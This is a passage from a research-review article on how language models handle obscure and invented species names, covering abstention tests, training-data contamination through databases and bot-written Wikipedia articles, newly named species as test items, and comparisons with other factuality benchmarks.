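The ranking at the top of the list is weak evidence. Gpt-5-nano accepted one name and gpt-5 accepted five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gpt-5-nano's one error could also come from a faulty name, which someone could check in a few minutes by looking up the bacterium it accepted.

Another odd result is that the smallest model in the GPT-5 family came first. Münch and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models generally did better, and the weakest models were mostly small or old. Among the top models, though, the ranking did not follow size. GPT-4o, a large and widely used model, did worse than several others, while gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, was among the best.

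None of the 57 models is from 2026. The team adds new models to its public dashboard, so the dashboard is a better guide to current systems than the article's ranking. Among recent models, the more accurate ones are still not always better at holding back wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general-knowledge test that rewards abstaining over answering wrongly, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, but Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly.

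### How the models treated real bacteria

Münch and colleagues gave 22 models the same detailed prompt for 3,884 real bacteria whose traits are well documented. An "NA" was now a false refusal, at least in the sense that information about the species is available. Gpt-5-nano and gpt-4 gave this answer about twice as often as the other models.

gpt-5-nano's first place may therefore not mean that it is the best at telling real species from invented ones. It accepted 0.5% of the invented bacteria. As a made-up example, suppose that it also rejected 10% of the real ones, while another model accepted 4% of the invented ones and rejected 5% of the real ones. The two error rates would add up to 10.5% for gpt-5-nano and 9% for the other model, which would be slightly better at telling them apart.

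All the models chose the same label for only 91 of the 3,884 real species. For 456 species, the replies included all four labels, so at least one model rated the bacterium as extensively documented while another answered "NA".

Münch and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to the names themselves. *Metamycoplasma arthritidis*, for instance, is a recent name for a bacterium that microbiologists had long called *Mycoplasma arthritidis*. Other difficult names had variant Latin endings, such as *terra* and *terrae*, or contained "pseudo-", as in *Rhodopseudomonas pseudopalustris*.

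An "NA" for a new name may therefore mean only that the model does not recognise the name, though it could still have learned about the organism. Researchers testing abstention should also ask about the older name, in a separate session. If the model recognises only one of the names, it has failed to connect them, which is a different problem from never having learned about the bacterium.

### Do the ratings follow the amount of text?

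Münch and colleagues checked the models' ratings against the number of Google results for each species. The rank correlation was 0.70 for gpt-4 and 0.36 for gpt-4o-mini. gpt-4o-mini rated 1,391 species as extensively documented, while gpt-4 gave that rating to 111.

These correlations show that the models have some idea of which bacteria are famous, but they are weaker evidence that the models can assess their own knowledge. The detailed prompt told the models to judge a species partly by the number of scientific articles about it, so a model could largely follow the prompt by estimating the species' fame, even if it knew nothing else about it.

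The calculation also left out every "NA". If a model gave "NA" for the most obscure species, its correlation would exclude them, so two models' correlations could be based on rather different sets of bacteria. A fairer analysis would count "NA" as the lowest rating, or compare the models only on species that all of them had rated.

### Does a high rating mean a correct answer?

A better check is to compare a model's rating of how well it knows each species with the accuracy of its answers about that species. Münch and colleagues did this for bacterial traits. Balanced accuracy rose from 72.6% for species rated "limited" to 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". This measure gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one.

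The upward trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not steep. Discarding all the "limited" answers would remove many correct ones and leave many errors among the rest. One likely reason is that models can guess many traits from the genus, even for species they barely know.

The effect of keeping only the "extensive" answers varied greatly by trait. With the best model for each trait, balanced accuracy rose from 69.5% to 98.1% for the Gram stain and from 79.4% to 90.9% for whether the bacterium causes plant disease. It hardly changed for whether the bacterium can move and fell by seven percentage points for tolerance of extreme environments.

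The improvement for the Gram stain may be partly an artefact. Models did badly on bacteria with a variable Gram stain, and balanced accuracy gives these few species as much weight as the much larger positive and negative groups. If models got nearly all the positive and negative species right but only about one in eight of the variable ones, balanced accuracy would be roughly 70%. Restricting the test to famous species could raise the score simply by removing most of the variable ones.

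Münch and colleagues also used the ratings to fill gaps in the trait data, keeping only answers about species that the model claimed to know extensively. They then checked a sample of these answers with an AI agent that searched the web and the literature. The check gave a clear result for 26 answers, and published sources supported 21 of them (81%). Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so roughly 10% to 40% of the entries could be wrong.

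The traits test could not show whether a model would have admitted ignorance, because its prompt required a choice for every trait. When combining the two prompts, it makes sense to ask for the rating first and request traits only if the rating is high enough. Researchers could also use invented names in the traits prompt. If a model called a bacterium unknown in one session but gave it a cell shape, a Gram stain and a biosafety level in the next, this would show that its caution did not carry over to a prompt without the "NA" option.

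### Obscure real things and invented ones

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared how models treat obscure real things and invented ones. They asked about little-known artworks from local galleries, research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and artworks and papers that do not exist. Questions about real and invented items followed the same templates, such as a request for a painting's dimensions or a paper's authors. There were 50 questions each for real artworks, invented artworks, real papers and invented papers.

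For both artworks and papers, the models gave more false answers about the obscure real items and abstained more often on the invented ones. One might expect the opposite, since a model has some chance of answering correctly about a real painting.

Fan and colleagues suggest that partial familiarity is the cause. An invented title usually does not appear consistently in the training data, so nothing about it prompts an answer. An obscure real title may have left a few traces, which puts the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where the title is partly familiar and a guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues' account of benchmarks that reward guessing would explain why the model then guesses.

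The same thing could easily happen with a moss whose name appears in twenty checklists in a model's training data but never in a description. The checklists are evidence that the species exists, and the name contains enough hints for the model to generate a convincing paragraph about it.

The main part of the benchmark gives this explanation some indirect support. Fan and colleagues asked models to write longer answers with citations and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. On research questions without web search, GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode gave a faulty reference for 28% of its claims and a source that did not support the claim for 74%. Fan and colleagues suggest that papers' titles are repeated many times on the web, while the details appear only in the full text. Bare checklists similarly repeat species' names without giving details about the species.

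Web search reduced the share of faulty references to 6%, but the cited source still did not support the claim in 52% of cases.

Bang and colleagues found a similar pattern with places. They invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often. According to their appendix, models accepted inventions most often for places in the middle group. One sentence in the main text gives the middle group the lowest rate, but this is probably a mistake, because the explanation after it fits only a higher rate. Bang and colleagues suggest that models know enough about famous places to recognise an invention, and notice when they know little about obscure ones.

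### Other explanations

The comparison in *HALLUHARD* uses only 50 questions per category, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and only large differences mean much. The scoring also favors the real items, because an answer about a real painting may be correct, whereas any specific answer about an invented one is a hallucination. This makes the result more striking, but it also makes the abstention rates easier to compare than the hallucination rates.

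A bigger difficulty is that invented items may look invented. One made-up artwork is called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", while a real one is called "Surface 6". A model could reject the first without using any knowledge of art, because it sounds like a title from a novel. Plausibility ratings like those that Jung and Gonen collected would help to rule this out.

Pairing each real species name with an invented one in the same genus would control this much better. But the invented name would be partly familiar, so by Fan and colleagues' reasoning it should also lead models to fabricate. This may be why GPT-4o accepted so many more invented species than invented businesses. The contrast between real and invented things could therefore be smaller for species than for paintings, or even disappear.

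An experiment could separate the effects of genus and epithet familiarity by testing all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar parts. If partial familiarity matters, models should accept names with two familiar parts most often and names with none least often. The experiment would need to use the same prompt throughout and only grammatical names.

### Can invented names stand in for rare species?

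The results of Fan and colleagues suggest that invented names, which Jung and Gonen propose as a proxy for rare things, work better for comparing models than for estimating how often they fabricate. A model that often abstains on invented names probably also often abstains on rare species. But it could still fabricate much more often about rare species, so a low false acceptance rate on invented names could be falsely reassuring.

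There is also evidence that models can handle obscure species reasonably well. Atuhurra and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to abstain, and it gave a wrong habitat for only about 9% of the endangered arthropods, partly because it declined to describe about half of them. All the arthropods had Wikipedia pages, however, so they were not among the most obscure species.

Thinking mode has mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking mode on, especially on the obscure real items, but Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models abstained less. They suspect that effective thinking makes a model better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, but thinking could just as well help it build a plausible answer from hints.

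A model's internal activity might show which of these explanations is right. Researchers could record an open model's activity as it processes the names of famous, obscure and invented species, and look for a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If partial familiarity causes fabrication, the model should fabricate most when the signal is strong but it cannot supply correct facts about the species. A correlation would not be enough, because famous genera could produce both the signal and the guesses. Researchers would also need to strengthen or weaken the signal artificially and see whether the model's willingness to abstain changes.

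OLMo 2 would suit such an experiment because its training text is public. Researchers could compare species that appear in that text only in bare lists with species that are mentioned equally often but properly described at least once. If the model fabricates more about the listed species than about invented ones in the same genera, exposure to a name without any facts probably causes the extra fabrication.

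## Have models already trained on the databases?

Most large language models have probably trained on copies of taxonomic records, because the records are free to download and many websites repeat them. The effect on a test depends on whether a model learned facts about a species, memorised rows of a database or saw the test questions themselves.

### Facts, rows and questions

Suppose a test asks which family a moss belongs to. Researchers want to measure the kind of knowledge a model gains from botanists' descriptions of the moss. But a model trained only on a checklist could also answer correctly, by memorising a row containing the moss's name, author, year and family. That model does know the family in a narrow sense, but its answer doesn't show that it knows anything else about the moss, such as where it grows.

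Training on the test questions does more damage, because the score no longer measures what the model knows about species outside the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one question, and the models could keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions that were not in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

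The researchers also recalculated the average scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place among the four models to last. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them.

*Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes training on an exact test question, on a paraphrase of it, on the document behind it, and on a later discussion of the test. Each can raise scores by a different amount. For questions about species, the document behind the question is the most likely source of contamination, because the answer key is usually a public website.

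### How records reach the training data

GBIF, NCBI Taxonomy and Wikidata all offer their contents as bulk downloads. Many databases also have a web page for each species, and programs that collect training text can copy these pages like any other.

Wikidata is a particularly likely route into training data, and its licence lets anyone reuse the data without restriction. *Wikidata for botanists* (von Mering, Leachman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it held about 4.1 million taxa (named groups of organisms) in May 2025, including 3.2 million species. The Catalogue of Life's base release has far fewer species, partly because Wikidata gives synonyms their own entries.

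A Wikidata entry is a set of short statements that a program can easily convert into prose. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training collection of about two trillion tokens, part of which consists of Wikidata statements converted into plain sentences in about 300 languages. A database field can therefore become ordinary training text even if nobody has written about the species.

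Wikispecies, a species directory run by the same foundation as Wikipedia, adds another set of pages. It had about 900,000 articles in January 2025.

### Species articles written by a bot

Wikipedia contains millions of articles that programs made from databases. The best-known program is Lsjbot, which the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson wrote long before ChatGPT. Lsjbot, which isn't a language model, puts facts from databases into a few hundred sentence templates, such as "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family" (Phiddian, 2025, *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*).

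Lsjbot produced a couple of million articles on plants and animals, mostly in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, but also in Waray and Swedish. The Cebuano Wikipedia now has about 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except English. In July 2015, roughly 96% of its 1.21 million articles were about living things. Lsjbot has been largely inactive since 2021, but its articles remain online.

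Developers have not usually filtered out such articles. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) reports that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models included every article, regardless of quality or subject. Companies may filter more strictly now, and most do not reveal which language editions they use.

Copying also spreads mistakes. In 2013 Lsjbot wrote the Swedish Wikipedia's millionth article, about an Australian butterfly called *Erysichton elaborata*. An editor commenting on The Signpost's *The Swedish Wikipedia's controversial two-millionth article* (2015) pointed out that no taxonomist seemed to have ever used that name. Thomas Pennington Lucas described the butterfly in 1900 as *Lycaena elaborata*, and taxonomists later treated it as part of another species.

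The editor first blamed Wikipedia for inventing the combination, but another commenter traced it further back. In 2005, the Catalogue of Life copied a record from LepIndex, a database of butterfly and moth names. LepIndex updated its record in 2011, but the Catalogue kept the old one and labelled the name "provisionally accepted". Lsjbot then copied the Catalogue. This history comes from a discussion among volunteers, but it is detailed enough to show how one faulty record can appear to have several independent sources.

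Wikidata can preserve old records in the same way. In *Paying it forward*, Seah (2023) checked the Wikidata links for 5,721 plant species found in Germany. Eighty-three pointed to GBIF records that GBIF had since deleted. Another 162 (2.8%) pointed to the wrong record, almost always because of a homonym. Even the sunflower's entry linked to a record that GBIF had deleted in 2018.

### Why copies flatten the frequency range

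Copies of a list add roughly the same number to the document count of every species on it, which hides much of the difference between obscure and famous species. The table shows how 60 such copies affect the counts for three imaginary species.

| Species | Documents that describe it | Copies of the list | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure moss | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| Better-known moss | 300 | 60 | 360 |
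| Famous tree | 30,000 | 60 | 30,060 |

The better-known moss has 100 times as many descriptions as the obscure one, but its total count is less than six times as high. Even a moss with no descriptions would have a count of 60, so no species on the list would fall in the bands below ten documents.

The copies can also narrow the gap between models' scores on famous and obscure species. If each copy gives the family, a model has 60 chances to learn the obscure moss's family and may name it correctly almost as often as the famous tree's. A model that does equally well on the families of famous and obscure species may therefore just have learned a list that covers both.

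Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, which reduces the problem. But a Cebuano article, a Wikidata sentence and a checklist page about the same species are worded differently, so they would probably all remain. Researchers who use an open corpus can exclude known lists and bot-written articles from their counts if the corpus records where each document came from, as Common Corpus does for most of its contents.

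### Searching for the questions and answers

The most direct check is to search the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for searching very large corpora. Its developers check a test question by taking the 50-character strings that start at each word and searching the corpus for exact matches. They call the question "clean" if fewer than 20% of the strings appear, "suspicious" if at least 20% but fewer than 80% do, and "dirty" if at least 80% do.

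This method works poorly for short questions about species. "Which family does *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* belong to?" has 53 characters, so it yields only one string of the required length, and the result can only be 0% or 100%. A program may also have written the question recently, and then the search will find nothing even if the corpus contains the answer hundreds of times. It is more useful to search for documents that contain both the species' name and the answer, and then check how many are lists.

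Such a search is impossible when companies keep their training data secret. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web instead, assuming that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. In its tests, web search detected online questions more accurately than exact searches of open corpora, partly because it can find reworded versions. For taxonomic facts, though, a web search is too broad. Nearly every species in a public database has a page somewhere, so the check would flag almost the whole test.

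### Testing the model for memorised rows

Researchers can also look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) describes a test in which the model is given several consecutive rows from a random part of a table and has to write the next row word for word. Another version uses the opening rows of the file instead.

Failing these tests is weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on a dataset. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied the tests to well-known public datasets, and all the models did very badly on Adult and Titanic, two of the most popular. On Iris, a small table of flower measurements, one Qwen model completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and one Llama model completed five. The tests have no rule for how many correct rows count as contamination.

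Success on a checklist can also be misleading, because consecutive rows often share a genus and family, which a model can copy from the previous row. Only details that the model can't work out from the surrounding rows, such as the next epithet with its author and year, are good evidence of memorisation.

*Excess Separability* describes a different test, based on the order of the questions in a file. If the order is arbitrary, a model that assigns it a higher probability than shuffled versions has probably trained on the file. But most checklists are alphabetical, and a model may assign alphabetical order a higher probability without having trained on the list. Researchers would need a file in an arbitrary order, and the test would still miss a model that had learned the same records from separate web pages.

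### Comparing listed and unlisted facts

A more practical check for a species test is to compare a model's accuracy on facts that are in the database with its accuracy on facts that are not. For an obscure beetle, the checklist usually gives the author and year, but only the original description gives its body length and the plant it was collected on. If the model's accuracy on authors stays high for more obscure species but its accuracy on facts missing from the checklist falls sharply, it has probably learned from lists.

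The two kinds of questions may not be equally hard to guess, so each needs its own guessing baseline.

Mistakes in the database can provide even clearer evidence. ERNIE reproduced one HumanEval problem with the original misspelling "examble", which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Taxonomic databases also contain distinctive errors. A model that placed *Qipengyuania* in Sphingomonadaceae might have learned this from the old GBIF entry, though it could also have guessed a related family. A model that described *Erysichton elaborata* as a butterfly named by Lucas in 1900 would be harder to explain unless it had trained on the faulty record or one of its copies.

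### Fresh questions for each run

To prevent models from learning the questions themselves, researchers can sample new species and write new sentence templates for each round of testing. They should keep the questions private until the round is over. Changing only the wording protects less well, because a model may have memorised which answer goes with each species.

Small changes to a familiar test can lower scores considerably. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks were harder, so a fair comparison needs new questions of the same difficulty.

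Invented names could also reveal whether test questions have leaked into training data. Some tests ask the same question about thousands of real species, so a base model that continued the pattern might produce a real test question by chance. It would be very unlikely to produce a particular invented name, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, unless it had seen the name before. Researchers could put a few unpublished invented names in each test file and check whether later models produce them.

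None of this prevents a model from having memorised the database. A new question about an old row is still answerable from that row.

### Species named after the model's training

One way to avoid this problem is to ask about species that taxonomists named after the model finished training. Taxonomists described an average of more than 16,000 new species a year between 2015 and 2020, including more than 10,000 animals, about 2,500 plants and about 2,000 fungi, according to the University of Arizona's *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests*. The highest annual total in that period was 17,044, in 2020, according to India Today's *Scientists are discovering new species faster than ever*.

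At that rate, six months would supply about 8,000 names. Even if only a quarter of them had reached a database, there would be enough for a test of 1,000 or more names.

The names of species that nobody had written about before a model's training ended have an advantage over invented names. Taxonomists chose them for real organisms, so they have natural grammar and the usual hints about places and appearance. If a closed-book model gives specific details about one of these species, it must be guessing from the name.

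Accuracy on newly named species is also a good baseline for how well a model can guess. Suppose a model gives the right family for 92% of older species and 90% of new ones from the same genera. Almost all its success on the older species could then come from recognising the genus. If the figures for habitat were 60% and 25%, the model would probably know a good deal about the older species themselves.

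A reply that there is no such species is wrong, but the new name could not have been in the model's training data. Researchers should therefore count such replies separately from other errors.

### Which names are really new?

The date a species enters a database does not show when taxonomists named it. *Catalogue of Life 2025* (Plata and Bánki, 2025) reports that the Catalogue added 48,766 accepted species names in a year. That is about three times as many species as taxonomists describe annually. Researchers should use the year of publication instead, and then check the original article.

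A new name can also belong to a species that was already known. When taxonomists move a species to another genus, they create a new name called a new combination, and a model may know the species well under its former name. World Flora Online counts new names and new combinations separately by year. For plants and animals, parentheses around the original author usually identify a new combination, so a program can remove most new combinations.

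A species name without parentheses around its author's name can still belong to an organism that was already known. A taxonomist may replace a homonym with a new name, or decide that a familiar species is two species and name the second. A model could then have learned a lot about the organism before the new name existed. The safest choices are species that had no earlier name and that the original article describes from newly collected specimens.

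Even a truly new name may have appeared online before its formal publication, in a preprint, a thesis or the label on a genetic sequence. A text search can catch some of these earlier appearances. Later stages of training may also include text from after a model's stated training cutoff, so it is safer to use only names that first appeared, in any form, after the release date of a fixed version of the model.

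A test of newly named species can't replace a test of older ones. Nearly all newly named species are obscure, and by definition the model has learned nothing about them under their new names. The test also may not work on the next model, which could have trained on the articles that describe these species.

### A poppy named by translation software

Some machine-made names are already in ordinary use. Around the end of 2024, the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh described an online discussion about exchanging seeds of a supposedly new poppy, *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*. The name traced back to a Chinese botanical website's page for *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata*. The page gave the correct scientific name, but Google's automatic translation had turned the plant's Chinese common name into something that looked like Latin. Somebody took it for a real name, and others repeated it.

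The Edinburgh botanists help run World Flora Online's plant list. They use the term "zombie names" for false names that keep returning, and they record these names instead of deleting them so that nobody has to investigate the same mistake twice.

The episode led them to try an early version of ChatGPT. They gave it 30 common names of British plants in the daisy family and asked for the scientific names. Some answers were so obviously false that they asked again and told it not to make up any names. They judged that it still made up more than half.

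Some of the names ChatGPT made up did not appear in the literature. For Beacons Hawkweed, it gave *Hieracium beaconsense* instead of *Hieracium breconicola*, a clumsy attempt to put "Beacons" into Latin. For Fleshy-leaved Hawkweed, it gave "*Hieracium* fleshy-leaved".

Other guesses happened to match real names. For Wide-stalked Dandelion, ChatGPT answered *Taraxacum platycarpum*, a dandelion from Japan and Korea. The British plant is *Taraxacum euryphyllum*. A program that only checked whether each answer was in a database would have accepted the wrong species.

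The botanists did not present this as a serious assessment, and it provides little evidence about current models. The sample was small, and hawkweeds and dandelions are unusually difficult because botanists have named thousands of very similar kinds. Having so many names also made lucky matches more likely. The examples are still useful for designing a test, because they show that a model can make up an answer that happens to be a real name.

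### How an invented name could later pass as real

The Edinburgh botanists worry that people will put thousands of false names into reports and datasets written with AI, and that future models will train on them. An invented name might appear in an environmental assessment, then in a dataset based on it, and then in a model's answer, and each copy would make the name look better established.

Databases could pick up the same names. Programs already add names to the Catalogue of Life's extended release from many outside sources, and *Erysichton elaborata* shows that a false name can spread between databases and Wikipedia even when no language model is involved. Wikipedia could also spread such names if they appear in AI-written text. Phiddian cites estimates that AI had written 1% to 2%, or perhaps as much as 5%, of the encyclopaedia by early 2025. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the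 use of language models to write articles, with a few exceptions, but the ban doesn't remove AI-written text from other websites.

Once an invented name is in circulation, it can distort the results of an abstention test in either direction. A published paper now gives *Penapis lusitanica* as an example of an animal that doesn't exist, so a later model might reject the name because it trained on that paper rather than because it recognises the limits of its knowledge. If somebody posted models' false descriptions of the animal, another model might learn those and accept the name. Its answer would still be false, but it would have a basis in the training data.

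Inventing new names for each round reduces both risks. Researchers should also check the data policy of any company whose model they test online, because the company receives the names in every prompt.

The Edinburgh botanists think an official global register of scientific names is the only real solution, though taxonomists have long resisted one. A complete register would let anyone check whether *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis* was a published name, but it wouldn't show whether the name had already appeared on gardening forums and in a model's training data.

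## How does the method compare with other tests of rare knowledge?

Most general tests of rare knowledge cover far more subjects than taxonomic tests do, but few include anything as obscure as a moss mentioned in a handful of documents. Results so far suggest that a model's score on species only roughly predicts how it will handle questions about people, places or laws.

### Where the questions come from

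PopQA and Head-to-Tail, from 2023 and 2024, are the tests most like taxonomic ones. Both turn Wikidata facts into questions by inserting names into fixed sentences, and both use Wikipedia page views to measure fame. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) lists them at about 14,000 and 18,000 questions. Both cover only real things. They are also fixed lists that newer models may have trained on, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

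OpenAI designed SimpleQA to be difficult rather than to cover both well-known and obscure subjects. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half of its 4,326 short questions correctly, on subjects from geography to television. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test based on questions that interest many users. Wikipedia supports every answer, and the developers kept only questions that were difficult for models.

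Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. They tested them on leading models and removed any questions that were too easy.

For the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues sort 44,754 well-written articles into ten levels of importance, by how closely other pages link to them, and draw 500 from each level. A language model writes a question from a random section of each article and then answers it from the same section. Human reviewers checked a sample of 250 answers and found 97.2% correct.

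Other tests require longer answers. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) pick random items from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and ask for about 200 words on each, including three particular facts, such as an actor's occupation, birthplace and children. Braslavski and colleagues' own test, RiDiC, covers 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. A program splits each answer into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia.

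*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asks a model to list every fact it knows about a random Wikipedia subject. Its test, BeQu, measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's statements that reference texts support, and recall is the share of the reference texts' facts that the model gives.

| Test | Size | Control of obscurity | Invented items | Abstention | Example of a result |
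|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic tests | Up to millions of species | Counts in text or outside proxies | As many as needed | Depends on the design | gpt-5-nano accepted 0.5% of invented bacteria |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 questions (1,000 in the Verified version) | None; chosen for difficulty | No | Recorded separately from errors | GPT-4o and Claude below 50% correct (2024) |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions in the first version | None; chosen for difficulty | No | Earns 0, while an error costs a point | Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 out of 100 (2026) |
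| HalluLens, Wikipedia questions | 5,000 new questions per round | Ten levels of page importance | In separate tests | Counts as a false refusal | GPT-4o 53% correct (2024 model) |
| KGHaluBench | New questions per round | Estimated difficulty, used to weight scores | No | Earns 1 point out of 3 | — |
| RiDiC | 3,000 items | Three levels of page views | No | No separate score | GPT-5: 55% to 67% of facts supported |
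| BeQu | 10,000 items | Number of Wikidata statements, in one experiment | 100 | Lowers recall but not precision | GPT-5.4: 67% precision, 26% recall (2026) |

### Difficult questions and rare subjects

Hard questions can be about familiar things. One AA-Omniscience question, for example, is about the heating value of coke, a common industrial fuel made from coal. If a test's makers choose questions because models miss them, the test can't show how accuracy changes with rarity.

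This way of choosing questions also makes wrong reference answers more common. Suppose that 2% of candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and that models miss all of these and 20% of the others. If the test keeps only the missed questions, about 9% of them will have a wrong reference answer.

In KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues measure fame with seven statistics, such as page views and links to other items. But their estimate of difficulty depends partly on models' past scores, which they use to weight different kinds of items and facts. Researchers who sample species by how often their names appear in text can set the frequency bands before testing any model.

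### Recent scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has the most recent results. Models are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. Total scores range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

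Scores have risen quickly since then, even though version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. On that version, Artificial Analysis reports 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% correct and only 5% wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, Gemini 4 Carbon would average about 0.45 points per question and Claude Fable 5.1 almost zero.

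Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly. In an earlier set of *AA-Omniscience* results, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question it did not know, which was probably most of the test.

### Refusals and errors on HalluLens's Wikipedia questions

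Bang and colleagues report their 13 models' errors as a share of attempted answers. The table converts these to shares of all questions, which makes the models easier to compare.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 73% | 14% |

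GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, but Llama 3.1 405B would lead under AA-Omniscience's rule, with a score of 20 to GPT-4o's 9.

All 13 models gave more correct answers about more important pages. They tended to decline more questions about the least important pages. This was especially true of the Llama and Claude models, while GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo seldom declined at any level. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet answered, they made more errors on less important pages. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate on attempted questions stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level, although that level may be too high.

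Bang and colleagues give *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, as an example of an obscure subject. It is obscure compared with World War II, but it has a well-written Wikipedia article, so it is much better documented than most species in the Catalogue of Life.

### Rivers, earthquakes and cars

RiDiC includes a river only if it has an English Wikipedia page that editors do not mark as too short, because Braslavski and colleagues needed the pages to check the answers. Of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page and 17,783 have one that meets this requirement. The requirement therefore excludes about 96% of the rivers, and even the "rare" rivers in RiDiC are among the best documented.

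Even so, fame had a large effect. The table shows the share of GPT-5's statements that the subject's Wikipedia page supported. Each level of fame accounts for about a third of all page views in its category, so the top level contains only a few subjects.

| Subject | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% |

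Part of the drop may come from shorter Wikipedia pages, because a true statement counts as unsupported if the page doesn't mention it. When Braslavski and colleagues added other pages from a Wikipedia search, the gap for rivers shrank from 24 percentage points to 13.

The smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, dropped more steeply. Llama's precision on rivers fell from 58% to 25%.

The names may also explain some of the differences between subjects. "2019 East Azerbaijan earthquake" contains the year, the place and the type of disaster, and "Renault Avantime" contains the manufacturer. A river's name often reveals much less, and all three models had their lowest overall scores on rivers. Names in other subjects can contain clues, as species names do, so a guessing baseline would be useful in many other tests too.

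### Why GPT-5.4 was less precise about famous subjects

In most tests, models are more accurate about famous subjects, but BeQu gave a more complicated result. In June 2026, Giordano and Razniewski grouped its subjects by number of Wikidata statements and tested three models on 200 subjects from each group.

| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
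| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

GPT-5.4's recall rose 13 points with popularity, while its precision fell seven points. Each figure comes from a sample of 500 facts, so the rise is too large to be chance, but the fall is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

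The prompt probably caused much of the fall. In it, Giordano and Razniewski told models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only five or ten. A longer list will usually include facts the model is less sure of. In a separate test, they varied the suggested number of facts. Going from the smallest range to larger ones raised GPT-5.4's recall from 21% to as much as 28% and lowered its precision from 66% to between 52% and 59%.

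The reference texts could also contribute. They come from the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, which contain on average only 41% of the information found in 200 pages. There is more to know about a famous subject, so the texts may leave out more of a model's true statements. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's precision rose on the same subjects.

The result therefore shows that how much a model writes can vary with the subject's fame, not that GPT-5.4 knows less about famous things. Short questions about species avoid this problem because the model has to supply one fact of the same kind whether the species is famous or obscure.

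BeQu also includes 100 invented subjects, some plausible and some absurd, such as the "Milan Flying Public Transport System". The prompt told models to return an empty list for anything they didn't know.

| Model | Invented subjects described | Facts invented | Facts per subject described |
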